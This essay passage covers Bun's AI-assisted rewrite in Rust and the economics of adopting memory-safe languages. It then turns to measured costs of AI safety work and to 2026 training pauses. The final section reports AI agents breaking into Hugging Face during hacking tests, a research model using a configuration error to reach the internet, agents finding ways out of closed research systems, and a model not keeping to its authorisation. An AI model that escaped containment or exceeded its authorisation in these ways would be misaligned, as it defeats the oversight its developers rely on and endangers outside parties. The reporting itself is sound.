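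The rewrite caused 19 known bugs in things that used to work, and the team has fixed them all. Several came from expressions that look alike in Zig and Rust but behave differently. Another came from an indexing mistake in the Zig code, which the translation copied and made easier to trigger. Bun's Zig version had run without bounds checks on Macs and Linux, so the mistake could have written past the end of an array there. The Rust version's bounds checks stopped the program instead.

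The Rust version was also 2% to 5% faster in Sumner's tests on Linux, even with the bounds checks. He credits optimizing the Rust and C++ code together, so the result is weak evidence about the speed of Rust itself. The rewrite removed many opportunities for memory bugs but did not make the whole product memory-safe. About 4% of the Rust code is in unsafe sections, and Bun still depends on large C and C++ components, including the engine that runs JavaScript.

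Sumner works at Anthropic, which sells the model he used, so both have an interest in the project looking successful. But outsiders can examine much of the work, because Bun's code is public. The company Prisma tested the new version for memory leaks and connection failures it had suffered before, and reported that they were gone. But *99.8% Test Coverage, 0.2% Undefined Behavior*, a post on a personal blog, quotes a complaint asking the project to "hire a real Rust dev".

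### The cost of a line

At Anthropic's public prices, the computation before the merge would have cost about $165,000. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, so this comes to

$$\frac{165{,}000}{535{,}496} \approx 0.31$$

dollars a line, about 3,200 times less than the industry estimate of $1,000. It would be wrong to conclude that AI has made rewriting 3,200 times cheaper. Sumner thinks that three engineers who knew Bun well could have rewritten it by hand in about a year. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year, that is $900,000. The table compares these figures with Intel's translation of libgit2, which cost about 55 cents for each of some 4,600 functions and other pieces of code.

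| Rewrite | Cost per line | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Industry estimate for old code | $1,000 | Not specified |
| Bun by hand (Sumner's estimate) | $1.68 | Three engineers for a year, at an assumed $300,000 each |
| Bun with AI | $0.31 | Computation before the merge |
| libgit2 with AI | $0.02 | Computation for the first translation, before repairs |

On these figures, AI made the Bun rewrite about five times cheaper. Most of the gap between $0.31 and $1,000 would exist without AI, so the two figures probably describe different kinds of job. Wallach doesn't name the source of the industry estimate or break it down, but it may include testing on special hardware, safety certification and work on programs whose authors left long ago. Bun, by contrast, was about five years old, its creator was still in charge, and its team had already built an excellent set of tests. The $165,000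 also excludes Sumner's own time, the regressions and 11 later rounds of security review.

Saving time may have mattered more to Bun than saving money. Sumner says his team could not have stopped fixing bugs and adding features for a year, so it would never have done the rewrite by hand. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely thinks other teams could do the same if they have a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough set of tests and a large enough budget for computation. Many owners of old C code lack at least the thorough tests.

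### Plans for much larger rewrites

Well before the Bun rewrite, the Institute for Progress's *The Great Refactor* (2025) proposed using AI on a far larger scale. It called for a non-profit to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust before 2030. It put the cost at $100 million, or $1 a line, and wanted the US government to pay. Companies have a reason to secure their own code, but many of them depend on libraries that a few volunteers maintain, and each company would benefit if another paid to replace those libraries. The proposal deals with this externality through a subsidy.

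The Institute estimated that the work would save about $2 billion. It assumed that a vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix, that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, and that each exploited one costs $4.8 million. The expected cost of a vulnerability is then

$$3{,}000 + 0.005 \times 4{,}800{,}000 = 27{,}000$$

dollars. If 70% of vulnerabilities are memory bugs, savings of $2 billion require about 106,000 vulnerabilities in the 100 million lines, or 1,060 per million. This seems high for old libraries, since it is close to the historical figure for Android's C and C++, and people have already found many of those vulnerabilities. Even if only a tenth as many remain, though, the project would save $200 million, twice what it cost.

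Galen Hunt, a senior engineer at Microsoft, announced the even more ambitious goal of eliminating every line of C and C++ from Microsoft by 2030 in a job advertisement in December 2025. He aimed for a pace of a million lines per engineer per month. After reports that Microsoft was going to rewrite Windows, he clarified that it was not rewriting Windows in Rust with AI and that his team was researching tools for moving code between languages. Sumner's rewrite later ran at about 1.5 million lines a month, so Hunt's pace was more realistic than it sounded, at least for a program with good tests.

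Companies also use AI to translate TypeScript and Python programs into Rust, usually to make them faster or reduce their memory use. These projects show that rewriting has become easier, but they don't count as adoption of memory safety because TypeScript and Python are already memory-safe.

### AI that finds vulnerabilities

AI has also made old C code a greater burden to keep. To fuzz a library, somebody has to write a small program that feeds inputs to each function under test, and many functions never get one. Google (2024) had a language model write these programs for 272 C and C++ projects. These programs exposed 26 new vulnerabilities, even though conventional fuzzing had already run on those projects for hundreds of thousands of hours. One vulnerability, in OpenSSL, the library that had contained Heartbleed, had probably been there for two decades. By 2026, this kind of search had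 spread to a whole operating system, as the rise in reported Linux vulnerabilities showed.

Together, AI translation and AI bug-finding can change a firm's decision about whether to rewrite old code. In an earlier example, a firm needed 24 years to recover the time it spent rewriting an old component by hand. The table shows how that example changes if AI translation reduces the rewrite to two engineer-years, including review, and AI bug-finding doubles the work of fixing the old code.

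| | Half an engineer-year of fixes annually | One engineer-year of fixes annually |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite by hand (12 engineer-years) | 24 years | 12 years |
| Rewrite with AI (2 engineer-years) | 4 years | 2 years |

The pressure may not last, because AI can also help repair C code. Bun's developers have a fuzzer that sends each bug it finds to Claude, which proposes a fix for a person to review. If an owner could find and fix nearly all the memory bugs in an old library this way, a rewrite would prevent few more. But the owner would have to find the bugs before attackers did and keep checking every later change. A firm that can't keep up with the bug reports has a stronger reason to move to Rust.

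### Tests, review and consent

Tests check only the behaviour that somebody thought to test. Wallach points out that old programs often have poor tests and no specification besides the code, which makes it unclear what an "equivalent" translation would be. Some users may depend on behaviour that the programmers never intended. Ubuntu's new human-written utilities had bugs of this kind, and AI translation could produce such bugs faster.

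AI may be able to supply some of the missing tests. Intel's team had the model Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 small C libraries. In the median library, the tests ran 91% of the code's branches and cost $4.20. Translations guided by these tests were as good as those guided by tests written by experts. But none of the libraries had more than 3,500 lines, and tests made this way treat any mistakes in the C code as correct behavior.

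Review is harder to automate because its purpose is for a person to understand the code. The Institute for Progress expected human review to take longer than translation. Suppose an engineer can carefully review 200 lines an hour and works 1,800 hours a year. Reviewing 100 million lines would take about 280 engineer-years, which at $300,000 each would cost $83 million, most of the project's budget. Sumner read much of Bun's new code himself but relied on AI reviewers and tests for the rest. He also kept the Rust close to the original Zig so that his team would recognise it. Using more natural Rust, with less unsafe code, makes a translated program less familiar to the people who will maintain it.

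Those people also have to want the new version. Sumner could merge the Rust code into Bun because he was in charge of it. The volunteer who maintains a C library may not know Rust, and may not want to be responsible for 50,000 lines that a model wrote. If the volunteer refuses, somebody else has to maintain the translation as a separate project and copy every later change from the C version into it. The Institute therefore planned to involve maintainers early, give them tools and documentation, and persuade the makers of Linux distributions to adopt the new libraries. Even then, the Institute warned, some operators of critical infrastructure would keep running the old versions for fear of disrupting systems that work.

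## What caused the change and how fast it went

In 2005 a firm with a new device driver or browser component to write would almost certainly have used C or C++. By 2025 Google often used Rust. A simple condition helps to show what had changed. A software maker will use a memory-safe language for a component if

$$R + S < aD + B$$

where $R$ is the running cost over the component's life and $S$ is the switching cost. $D$ is all the damage the switch would prevent, whoever suffers it, and $a$ is the share of that damage that falls on the maker, for instance through emergency repairs and lost customers. $B$ is any other benefit to the maker, such as faster code review. Society as a whole bears all of the damage, so it gains from the switch whenever $R + S < D + B$.

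Suppose a company plans to sell a million units of a new router and is considering writing the router's software in Rust. The table gives assumed figures in millions of dollars.

| | For the maker | For society |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost (a faster chip, at $2 a router) | −2 | −2 |
| Switching cost | −6 | −6 |
| Avoided damage (the maker bears 10%) | +4 | +40 |
| Other benefits | +2 | +2 |
| Total | −2 | +34 |

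The company would lose $2 million by switching, so it stays with C, even though the switch would leave everyone together $34 million better off. It would switch if its costs fell by more than $2 million, if the other benefits more than doubled, or if it had to bear more than 15% of the damage.

Even a company that would gain $1 million by switching today has a reason to wait if it expects AI translation to cut the cost of switching by $3 million next year. The 21 researchers who called for common standards in 2025 warn that this reasoning could delay memory safety by decades, because there will always be some promising research to wait for.

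The size of $D$ depends on whether a measure removes a whole class of bugs or only some of them. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson imagined a program with a million bugs, each found on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug a year. A defender who tests for 10 million hours a year finds about 10,000 bugs, but has only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which don't follow from his assumptions. The corrected figures strengthen his argument.) He saw a possible solution in fixes that remove many bugs at once, such as a new compiler that eliminates every stack overflow, the kind of bug the Morris worm exploited. A memory-safe language also removes many bugs at once. If it removes 70% of the serious bugs, the attacker needs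 more than three years on average to find one, instead of one year.

### Who pays for insecure software

Anderson thought bad incentives caused at least as much insecurity as bad engineering did. His best evidence came from fraud at cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks suffered much less, even though they spent less on security, because they spent it more effectively. The countries surely differed in other ways, but the pattern is what one would expect if the American rule gave banks a larger $a$.

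Anderson used the economist George Akerlof's model of a used-car market to explain why buyers don't make up for a small $a$ by paying more for safe products. If a market has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers can tell them apart, buyers start by offering the average, $2,000. Nobody sells a good car at that price, so buyers learn to expect a bad one and offer $1,000. The good cars stay unsold, although some buyers would have paid $3,000 for one.

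Software may be worse than used cars in this respect. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006), point out that often even the seller doesn't know how secure a program is. They also explain that makers rush because customers reward new features and early release, and the company that dominates a market first tends to stay dominant. It can therefore be rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", as Anderson put it. The maker of an operating system also has a reason to avoid strict security rules, because they make work harder for the other firms it needs to write programs for its system.

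Legal liability would raise $a$ by making software companies pay for the damage their products cause. In *Information Security and Externalities*, Schneier (2007) argued that without liability, companies had no reason to put security before the next feature. He predicted that they wouldn't adopt security technologies, however effective, unless their incentives changed.

The 21 researchers applied this reasoning to memory safety in an article in *Communications of the ACM*. The maker gets the savings from keeping C at once, while the damage comes later and falls on many different people. Switching also takes engineers away from features that customers have asked for. The researchers also suspect moral hazard, in which companies take more risks because others bear the consequences. They describe a lack of information on both sides of the market, too. A buyer who wants memory safety has no standard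 way to ask for it or check that a product has it. According to the longer version of the article, there isn't even a widely used way to ask for stack canaries.

Buyers spend much of their security money on separate products meant to protect unsafe software. The 21 researchers compare these products to the kits that car owners once bought to correct dangerous designs. The products can also cause problems themselves, as in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused a widespread computer outage. The researchers attribute the outage to a memory-safety problem.

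The argument is persuasive but incomplete. The researchers call the market failure "potential" and leave a detailed analysis to others. They cite billions of dollars in damage from a small number of incidents without estimating how much of it a memory-safe language would have prevented, or how much that would have cost. Some of them also work for Google, Microsoft and Arm, which develop the technologies they recommend. Slow adoption is a market failure only if the benefits of switching would have outweighed all the drawbacks. For a kernel in 1990, a language that needed twice the memory might not have been worthwhile for society or the maker.

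Liability for software flaws is also hard to insure, because one flaw in a popular program can harm millions of customers on the same day and an insurer would face all their claims together. Anderson and Moore doubted that Microsoft could have bought insurance if the law had made it responsible for such losses. They still thought software makers had passed on far more of the risk than was good for society.

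### Testing the explanations against the dates

Two of the usual explanations for the delay are that other people bear the damage and that buyers can't see how safe a product is. Both were true in 1990 and still largely true when Google began writing Android code in Rust, so they can't explain why makers changed their minds when they did. Schneier's prediction was also too strong, because Mozilla and Google invested heavily in Rust without any new liability law.

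The lack of an adequate substitute for C fits the dates much better. The 21 researchers write that until Rust emerged, developers of fast, low-level systems software had no memory-safe language to use. Rust 1.0 came out in 2015, Mozilla put a large Rust component into Firefox in 2017, and Android's new policy followed about two years later. By mid-2025, a research group at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which builds prototypes for the US military, had spent six years bringing Rust into general use, according to MIT's *Memory safety is at a tipping point* (2025). Mozilla, Android and the laboratory have little in common commercially, so it is significant that all three moved within a few years of Rust's release.

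Some systems software could have been safer much earlier, so "no memory-safe language" is an exaggeration. Burroughs wrote an operating system in a form of ALGOL in the early 1960s, the Pentagon paid for Ada, and Microsoft's experimental system Singularity worked. Each of these had drawbacks for a company that sold a kernel or browser in the 1990s.

The main ideas behind Rust were available by the early 2000s, when John Boyland had published his work on borrowing and Cyclone's compiler was checking pointer lifetimes. But dozens of engineers needed about a decade to turn them into a language that firms could rely on. In the adoption condition, a company that develops a new language has a huge $S$, while most of $D$ and $B$ goes to its competitors and their customers. So the externality probably did prolong the wait for a language like Rust, more by discouraging investment in a substitute than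 by making firms refuse one that already existed.

Systems programmers began to switch when there was more C and C++ than ever. This suggests that old code was not the main obstacle to starting, since it should have made starting harder every year as it accumulated. They could switch because Rust can be introduced one component at a time. Legacy code does explain why the Linux kernel is still nearly all C, and why Android's programmers spend effort on tools that connect Rust with C++. As the 21 researchers point out, an entirely new system is rare, and even that has to work with existing unsafe software.

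Habit may have slowed adoption by a few years in some places, but it doesn't seem to explain a delay of several decades. Business programmers took up Java within about a decade, and many of Android's developers now write both Rust and C++. If habit had been decisive, adoption would have had to wait for a new generation of programmers. Habit is also the hardest explanation to test, because a programmer who dislikes a new language can usually find a technical reason as well. In Linux, where resistance was fiercest, the maintainers who objected also expected extra work from having Rust code depend on theirs.

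### What drove the change

Rust's main contribution was to reduce $R$. Earlier safe languages slowed systems software or increased its memory use for as long as people used it, and few defences that slowed programs by more than about 10% had spread widely. Rust left $S$ high at first, so one would expect the first adopters to be firms that stood to gain unusually large benefits from it.

Mozilla wanted to style web pages on several processor cores at once, which it had failed to do safely in C++. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, wrote a new Rust program to replace one based on the C web server NGINX. According to the 21 researchers, Cloudflare's engineers reported better security and reliability, as well as substantial gains in speed and efficiency. Cloudflare runs the program itself, so it didn't have to convince a buyer that the new version was safer, and it kept the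 savings from the efficiency gains. The program had a new design as well as a new language, so the speed gain can't be credited to Rust alone.

Google's Android team changed its policy because memory bugs were becoming more expensive to manage, which suggests that Google bore more of the damage than a typical maker. A company that supports phones for years has to investigate and repair each bug, and its name is on the product. Large firms also have more programmers who can make a mistake. Anderson and Moore observe that a program's correctness can depend on its most careless programmer. Suppose each programmer has a 99% chance of getting through a year without adding a serious memory bug. A team of ten then has about a 90% chance of adding none, but for a thousand programmers the chance is

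$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

or about one in 23,000. A small firm can hope to manage by hiring careful people. A company of Google's size can't, so a compiler that holds everyone to the same standard is worth more to it.

Published measurements came too late to persuade the first adopters. Mozilla had been paying for Rust for ten years when Microsoft reported in 2019 that memory bugs caused about 70% of its vulnerabilities, and Google could study its own bug records. The published figures probably helped engineers at other companies show their managers how common the problem was, and the security agencies relied on them heavily. Android's later results may have been more useful, because they showed that memory bugs became rarer after a real product adopted memory-safe languages. But nobody seems to have asked a broad sample of companies why they adopted Rust.

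Publishing individual vulnerabilities may have had an earlier effect, by giving makers immediate work on defects that had been hidden. Anderson and Moore describe research by Arora and colleagues, who found that makers produced fixes faster once a flaw was public. Attacks increased, but the number of reported vulnerabilities fell over time. If disclosure has this effect, it raises $a$ without any change in the law.

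Disasters alone did little to move programmers to memory-safe languages. The Morris worm of 1988 did not persuade Unix programmers to give up C, and after Heartbleed in 2014 the replacements for OpenSSL were also written in C. Hamed Okhravi of Lincoln Laboratory, one of the 21 researchers, attributes a recent change in attitudes partly to incidents and partly to the maturing of the technology. He told MIT that people often hear of a breach that cost billions of dollars when securing the system might have cost $10 million, and asked whether securing it would have been better. Society would have been better off, but the company that saves the $10 million often does not bear the loss. A disaster may therefore have more influence when a remedy already exists and the victims can choose whether to pay for it. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came two years after Rust 1.0, so it could have influenced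 later adopters, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

Government pressure can't explain the first adopters either. The NSA issued its first advice on memory-safe languages in November 2022, thirteen years after Mozilla began paying for Rust and about three years after Android changed its policy. A few weeks later, Google announced that Android 13 was the first version in which most of the new code was in a memory-safe language, and its programmers must have written that code before the advice appeared.

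The campaign may partly explain the changes to C++ that followed. Bjarne Stroustrup answered the NSA within weeks, and by 2024 the C++ standards committee was considering a Rust-like design as well as his safety profiles. C++26 then added library bounds checks to the standard. Google and Apple were already working on such checks for their own reasons, but the fear that governments would turn customers away from C++ gave the committee another reason to act. The campaign could also have affected suppliers to the US military, which has billions of lines of old C and C++ and can ask for memory safety in new purchases. Public money for CHERI and automatic translation reduces the cost of switching even for companies that ignore the agencies' advice.

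The success of an official push depends heavily on the product, as an earlier attempt with Ada shows. The Defense Department required the language for a time, but most systems programmers outside its projects kept using C and C++. The 21 researchers fear that requiring memory safety before the technology is ready for the systems covered could discredit memory safety altogether. The agencies' campaign began seven years after Rust 1.0, when they could point to working products, which may have made their advice more credible than it would have been in 2005.

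### How long each stage took

People who call the transition slow often count from a different date than people who call it fast. The table counts the years both from 1963, when Elliott's ALGOL 60 compiler checked array bounds, and from the release of Rust 1.0.

| Stage | Example | Date | Years since 1963 | Years since Rust 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early safe language | Elliott's ALGOL 60 compiler | 1963 | 0 | – |
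| Adequate substitute for C and C++ in systems software | Rust 1.0 | 2015 | 52 | 0 |
| First large adopter | Firefox's style engine | 2017 | 54 | 2 |
| Safe languages in most new code | Android 13 | 2022 | 59 | 7 |
| As much new Rust as new C++ | Android | 2025 | 62 | 10 |
| Safe languages in most installed code | Linux kernel | Not by 2026 | More than 63 | More than 11 |

It took 52 years for an adequate substitute to appear and two more for a large organization to use it. Calling Rust the first adequate substitute is a judgement, and anyone who thinks Ada was good enough would blame the industry for a much longer delay. Counting Mozilla as the first adopter also makes the wait look shorter, since Mozilla had funded Rust. Among companies that didn't develop Rust, the wait was four years, until Android changed its policy in about 2019. The result for Android 13 also includes code in Java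 and Kotlin, which Android's programmers had used for applications and parts of the system for years, so Rust accounts for only some of it.

The stages after 2017 describe the leading companies. The 21 researchers wrote in 2025 that even partial protections, such as pointer authentication, were rare outside a few well-funded companies. Makers of cheap cameras or factory controllers have probably not reached most of these stages.

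Most installed code will take longer to change because programmers keep old code. If a codebase doubles in size every $T$ years, programmers never remove old code, and a share $f$ of new code is memory-safe, then after $t$ years the unsafe share is

$$U(t) = (1-f) + f \cdot 2^{-t/T}$$

Google's simulation assumed a codebase that doubles every six years. If all new code is safe, the unsafe share falls to half after six years. If three quarters of new code is safe, reaching half takes about nine and a half years, and if only half is safe, the unsafe share never falls that far. A mature product that doubles every 20 years would take 20 years to reach half, even if its programmers stopped writing unsafe code at once.

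The danger from unsafe code can fall before the amount of unsafe code does, as it did in Android. The date when a software maker stops writing new unsafe code therefore matters more to users than the date when most of its code is safe.

Early growth is a poor guide to how long adoption will take. The amount of Rust in the Linux kernel more than quadrupled in the year to December 2025. If it kept quadrupling every year from 25,000 lines, it would reach 17 million lines, half the size of the kernel, in less than five years. But the kernel's Rust developers never planned to replace most of its C, and somebody has to write and review every new Rust driver.

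The 21 researchers give examples of rules that a government or large buyer could write if there were a common standard, but they don't propose a single target date for the whole industry. One rule would require strong memory safety in all Wi-Fi access points, cars and similar devices shipped after 2034. Another would require phones that run machine-learning models on private data to isolate that data from other programs by 2040. Their estimate for universal adoption is "likely multiple decades". The last period in their timeline ends in 2047, 32 years after Rust 1.0, and even then they expect small pools of unsafe code in old devices. MIT's article gives "likely decades", but it reports the views of Okhravi and his co-authors, so it isn't an independent estimate. Okhravi would give priority to critical parts such as a fighter jet's flight control, which he thinks engineers could make memory-safe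 within about five years.

The timeline assumes that adoption follows current trends, but the 21 researchers list events that could change it. Insurers might refuse to cover makers with poor engineering practices, or universities might teach the new tools to every student. Regulation faces a circular problem, because governments can reasonably require memory safety only when enough products have it, while makers are more likely to develop such products if they expect a requirement. AI systems might also slow the change by writing unsafe code faster than anyone can secure it. More AI-written C would make $f$ smaller in the formula above and cancel some of the benefit of AI tools that translate C into Rust.

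### How other technologies spread

Some security measures can protect a firm even if no one else uses them, but others work only after many people have adopted them, which gives every firm a reason to wait for someone else to go first. Anderson and Moore wrote in 2006 that SSH and IPsec, two methods of encrypting network connections, had spread widely because each firm gained from using them internally. More secure versions of the internet's address directory and routing system already existed, but their designers still had to work out how to get them adopted.

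Memory safety, like SSH, benefits those who adopt it even if others don't. A company that rewrites its image decoder in Rust gets a safer decoder whatever its competitors do. The need for everyone to move together therefore can't explain much of the delay, although early users of any language have few libraries to use. Anderson notes that credit cards took almost two decades to catch on, because shops wanted customers who had cards and customers wanted shops that took them. Rust had a milder form of this problem, which eased as programmers shared more packages.

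A closer comparison is with injection attacks on databases and web browsers. Engineers have dealt with these by providing programming interfaces that make it impossible or very difficult to write the coding mistakes that allow them. The 21 researchers report that this approach brought reported flaws close to zero in more than 100 systems, at little cost to each system once the shared tools existed. This suggests that a strict safety rule can spread quickly inside an organisation when somebody pays once for shared tools. The example is less informative about separate companies, which have to agree on who pays.

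*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. The theory behind this estimate resembles the adoption condition at the start of this section. In the paper's 2008 draft, a producer adopts a new method once its expected value covers the fixed cost of adopting it, so higher costs mean a longer wait.

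The 43 years between the creation of C and Rust 1.0 are close to the average wait for a new technology, but waits vary too widely for this to show that memory safety was typical. The 2008 draft gives a mean of 47 years and a standard deviation of 39, so waits of ten and eighty years are both within one standard deviation of the mean. The draft also attributes 54% of the variation to differences between technologies and only 18% to differences between countries. A technology's cost and how easily it fits with existing equipment may therefore matter more than who is adopting it. This is consistent with Java's quick success in business software and the long wait for memory-safe languages in kernels.

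Newer technologies have spread faster. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended the method to 31 technologies and 139 countries. It found an average lag of 41 years overall, 50 years for technologies invented before 1950, and 15 years for those invented after 2000. Rust was quick by that standard. It had a large adopter two years after its first stable version and eleven years after Graydon Hoare began work on it.

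These lags measure how long a technology takes to reach a country, not how much people use it afterwards. Fink and colleagues measure intensity of use separately and find that developing economies use new technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones. Memory-safe languages can also arrive without being widely used. Rust entered the Linux kernel in 2022 and still makes up less than 1% of its code. The studies also measure the time from invention to arrival in a whole country, which a lack of skills, finance or infrastructure can lengthen. American software companies already had computers and could buy or download a safe language as soon as it came out, so their wait of several decades is harder to excuse than the averages suggest.

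## What safer AI costs and whether developers have paid

Memory-safe languages spread in systems software once their runtime overhead had fallen and firms could benefit from them directly. Safety methods for AI are much younger, but researchers have begun to measure their "safety tax", which so far has taken the form of lost ability, extra computation and delay. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up some training time for safety.

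### Lost ability

The largest measured loss is in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of one such model on 1,000 harmful questions, one with brief refusals and the other with refusals that followed a long chain of reasoning. They then tested each version on mathematics and doctoral-level science, and used an automatic judge to count its harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

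| Version of the model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on long refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training the model on short refusals nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model reasoning worse than it had before its reasoning training. The safety training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors, so the loss of reasoning ability was almost the entire downside.

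The trade-off was different in two other reasoning models built from the same original. With long refusals, one lost a single point on the science questions, but its share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other lost eight points and became no safer, with its share of harmful answers rising slightly from 29.5% to 30.5%.

Huang and colleagues write that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. But their experiment is a harsh test, because the safety stage trained the model on the same 1,000 safety examples five times and on nothing else. A commercial developer would probably mix in other material. Some of the questions classed as harmful were also mild, such as one asking for a Spanish swear word.

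Later researchers have looked for ways to avoid the loss. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a method that trains the model on moderately difficult examples and rewards answers that pass automatic checks. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists others, including one that freezes the parts of the model most important for reasoning. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), earlier remedies reduced the loss but left a slight one.

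A model can also be both safe and good at reasoning. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models, and the three that best resisted attempts to make them misbehave were all reasoning models. But comparing finished models can't show how much better each would have reasoned without its safety training.

An average loss can also hide who bears it. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four openly available models with copies altered to remove their tendency to refuse. They asked harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), in English and five other languages. Another model judged which answer was more helpful. The researchers defined the cost of safety as the share of comparisons the altered copy won.

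For Google's Gemma 3, this penalty averaged 19.3 percentage points higher in the other languages than in English. The gap was 10.9 points for Qwen2.5 and only 0.6 for Llama 3.3, while Qwen3's penalty was 10.3 points lower outside English. The paper's summary says the penalty is consistently higher for non-English users, but it was clearly higher in only two of the four models. Yoon and colleagues attribute the Qwen3 result to its safety training, which they say has less effect outside English and so interferes less with helpful answers. When they compared only answers of similar length, the gaps for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 shrank to 13.3 and 8.0 points.

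These figures compare languages and don't show that safety training made the models less helpful overall. In a check of three models, the original versions beat the altered copies in about 68% of comparisons in English and 56% to 64% in Chinese, Korean and Thai, perhaps because the alteration slightly damaged the copies. The study is stronger evidence that the loss of helpfulness varies by language than that it is large. Much of the difference was in how much practical detail the answers gave, so a developer who tests mainly in English and counts only refusals could miss it.

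Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tried to build in safety earlier, during pretraining, when a model learns from a huge body of text. They trained small models from scratch on text that included about 1% invented documents about AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations. They then had the models choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of short scenarios. In one, an AI system designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the current system's goals.

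Training on the documents reduced bad choices from 45% to 9%. On questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Much of the effect remained after the usual later training. When the researchers gave both models a standard instruction to behave well, the ordinary model chose badly 34% of the time, and the model trained on the documents did so 9% of the time.

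Average scores on seven tests of ability fell from 49% to 45% when the documents appeared throughout pretraining, and to 47% when they appeared only near the end. Tice and colleagues call this loss minimal, but the larger drop is 8% in relative terms, and it was uneven. One version fell from 66% to 55% on a test of everyday physical reasoning, while another gained two points in school mathematics. Each training run took about 20,000 processor-hours, so the researchers couldn't repeat the runs to see how much of the difference was chance. The models were also far weaker than commercial ones, and choosing the right answer in a quiz is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

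Tice and colleagues argue that developers are more likely to use safety methods that are simple to introduce and only slightly reduce a model's abilities. Their own method seems designed with that in mind. It is easy to adopt because a developer only has to add text to the existing training material.

### Extra computation

The computing overhead of filtering requests has fallen, much as that of bounds checks did. Anthropic uses classifiers to detect and block requests for dangerous help, for example with chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version, from 2025, increased computing costs by 23.7%. Its successor, a year later, adds about 1%. The hypothetical company with 10,000 servers would need 2,370 more to run the first version and about 100 more to run the second.

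Part of the saving came from reusing the model's own computation. Anthropic had found that using a smaller Claude model to filter requests to a larger one raised running costs by about 25%. A probe, which is a small calculation on the intermediate numbers a language model already produces as it processes text, can estimate whether a conversation is harmful and adds very little cost.

The rest came from using the expensive check less often. The probe examines every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. If the probe costs a share $c_1$ of the model's own computation, the stronger classifier costs $c_2$, and the probe passes on a share $q$ of conversations, the overhead is

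$$c_1 + q\,c_2$$

Suppose the probe adds 0.2% overhead, the stronger classifier adds 40% on the conversations it checks, and the probe sends 2% of conversations to the classifier. The total overhead is then 0.2% + 0.02 × 40% = 1%. Apple similarly reduced the overhead of memory tagging by using tags only where protections with lower overhead were not enough.

The new system also makes Claude refuse fewer harmless requests. The first version refused an extra 0.38% of them, while the new one refused 0.05% during a month of real use. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the 1% is an estimate for Claude Opus 4, a large model. The same classifiers would probably add a larger share to the cost of a small one. They also address only certain kinds of misuse by customers, so their low cost is weak evidence of how expensive it would be to make sure that a model has no harmful aims of its own.

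### Delay

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to the evaluation group METR. On 7 August, OpenAI said it was slowing work on its next model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slow work on a model because of that model's hacking ability.

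OpenAI then disclosed that it had paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's concern to the break-in and to early evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. The company used the pause to isolate its training systems, monitor them more closely and strengthen its alignment training (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). OpenAI said it held back its largest planned run for longer because it wanted "more evidence of alignment" (quoted in Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*). That run restarted on 28 August.

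Anthropic announced a pause too. In a post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its closed research systems. The agents found several, and OpenAI fixed them before it resumed training on 1 October. It also barred internet access during training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

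During the second pause, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

If OpenAI's two pauses had stopped all its work, the company would have lost 25 days, or about 7% of a year. The actual loss is hard to estimate because some research continued and the largest run waited longer than two weeks. OpenAI also took on work that continues after a pause ends. It lists monitoring everything Astra does, including its written reasoning, and running an alignment test that a model must pass before the company's own staff may use it.

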